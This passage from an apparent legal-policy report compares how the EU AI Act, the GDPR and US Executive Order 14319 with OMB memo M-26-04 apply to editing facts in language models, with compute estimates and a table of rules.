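Meta trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The threshold is a third of that, or 2.1 × 10²⁴. The recipe by Slocum and colleagues uses 80,000 documents and web pages. If each has 1,000 tokens, training on them takes 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (80 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁹ operations. The threshold is about 62,000 times higher. Having another model write the documents takes more compute, but far too little to reach the threshold.

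If the company doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model, it uses a fixed threshold from the guidelines instead. The lowest is a third of 10²³ floating-point operations, about 1,000 times more than this edit needs. A ROME edit needs far less compute than this one, and a prompt edit doesn't count toward the threshold because it involves no training.

The result would be the same if the new fact were a wrong dose for a common medicine. A single false fact hardly changes how general or capable a model is, so the indicator is probably right for the Commission's question. But it doesn't measure the harm a false fact can do. If a company crossed the threshold, its duties would cover only its own modification.

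The AI Act has a different test for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A company that substantially modifies such a system takes on the provider's duties. A modification is substantial if the original assessment didn't foresee it and it affects the system's compliance with the Act, or if it changes the system's intended purpose. The test doesn't depend on compute, so adding a sentence to a prompt could qualify, as could replacing the weight file. If an edit made a hiring tool describe applicants like Holmen as criminals, this test would be much more useful than the one for general-purpose models.

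The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems, which include automatic logs, technical documentation, human oversight and accuracy standards, don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them. They now start on December 2, 2027, for systems in listed areas such as employment, education and credit, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Until the duties start, someone whom a hiring tool falsely describes as a criminal has to rely mainly on the GDPR and other existing laws. The amendment left the separate duties for general-purpose models in place.

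### What US agencies can ask to see

In the United States, Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed on July 23, 2025, sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. A model must be truthful when users ask for facts, and must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. It must also be ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

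Under the order, a vendor can be open about ideological judgments by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, test results or other documents. But the order directs the White House budget office to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to disclose specific model weights.

The budget office's guidance, memorandum M-26-04, issued on December 11, 2025, requires agencies to put the two principles into their contracts and to obtain enough information to judge whether a vendor complies. The basic package is an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model or system, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. An agency that needs more can ask about training, system prompts, tests and changes made by other companies. The guidance keeps the protection for weights.

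Suppose a chatbot that a vendor supplies to the State Department names the wrong German chancellor. The truthfulness principle covers the answer wherever the name came from. The department could find the error in the system prompt by reading it. If the name came from the weights, the department couldn't compare the weight files, so it would depend on the vendor's description of the training and on its own test questions.

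Both documents are executive policy. The order stays in force until a president revokes it or a court blocks it, and the budget office can replace its memo without going through Congress. They bind agencies and, through contracts, their vendors, but they give no rights to someone like Holmen.

### Effect, technique and size

The rules differ in whether they look at what an edit does, how the operator made it, or how much computing it took.

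| Rule | What decides whether it applies | Does the method of editing matter? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, accuracy | A false or outdated statement about an identifiable person | No, although it affects which remedies are available |
| GDPR, rights over the model itself | Whether someone can obtain personal data from the model | Yes, because a filter leaves the weights unchanged; Hamburg denies that these rights exist |
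| AI Act, model documentation | Being the provider of a general-purpose model | Yes, the documentation is about the model, and a prompt belongs to the system |
| AI Act, becoming a model's provider | A significant change, which the Commission judges mainly by compute | Yes, one-fact edits are far too small |
| AI Act, substantial change to a high-risk system (from December 2027) | The effect on compliance, or a new purpose | No |
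| US order, truthfulness | The answers of a model that an agency buys | No |
| US order, disclosure | What the agency needs to judge compliance | Yes, vendors can show prompts but rarely have to show weights |

The rules based on effect suit fact editing better, because a short edit can do as much harm as a long training run. But someone has to notice the effect first. Holmen found the false story about himself because he asked. If the story had appeared only in answers to an employer, he might never have known to complain.

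The legal gap is largest for false facts that aren't about a person. Suppose a small company edits an open model so that it recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, then publishes the new weights. The false dose isn't personal data, and the edit is far too small to make the company a provider of the model under the Commission's indicator. The company may be liable under other laws if someone is hurt, but none of the EU rules in the table would require it to announce the change.
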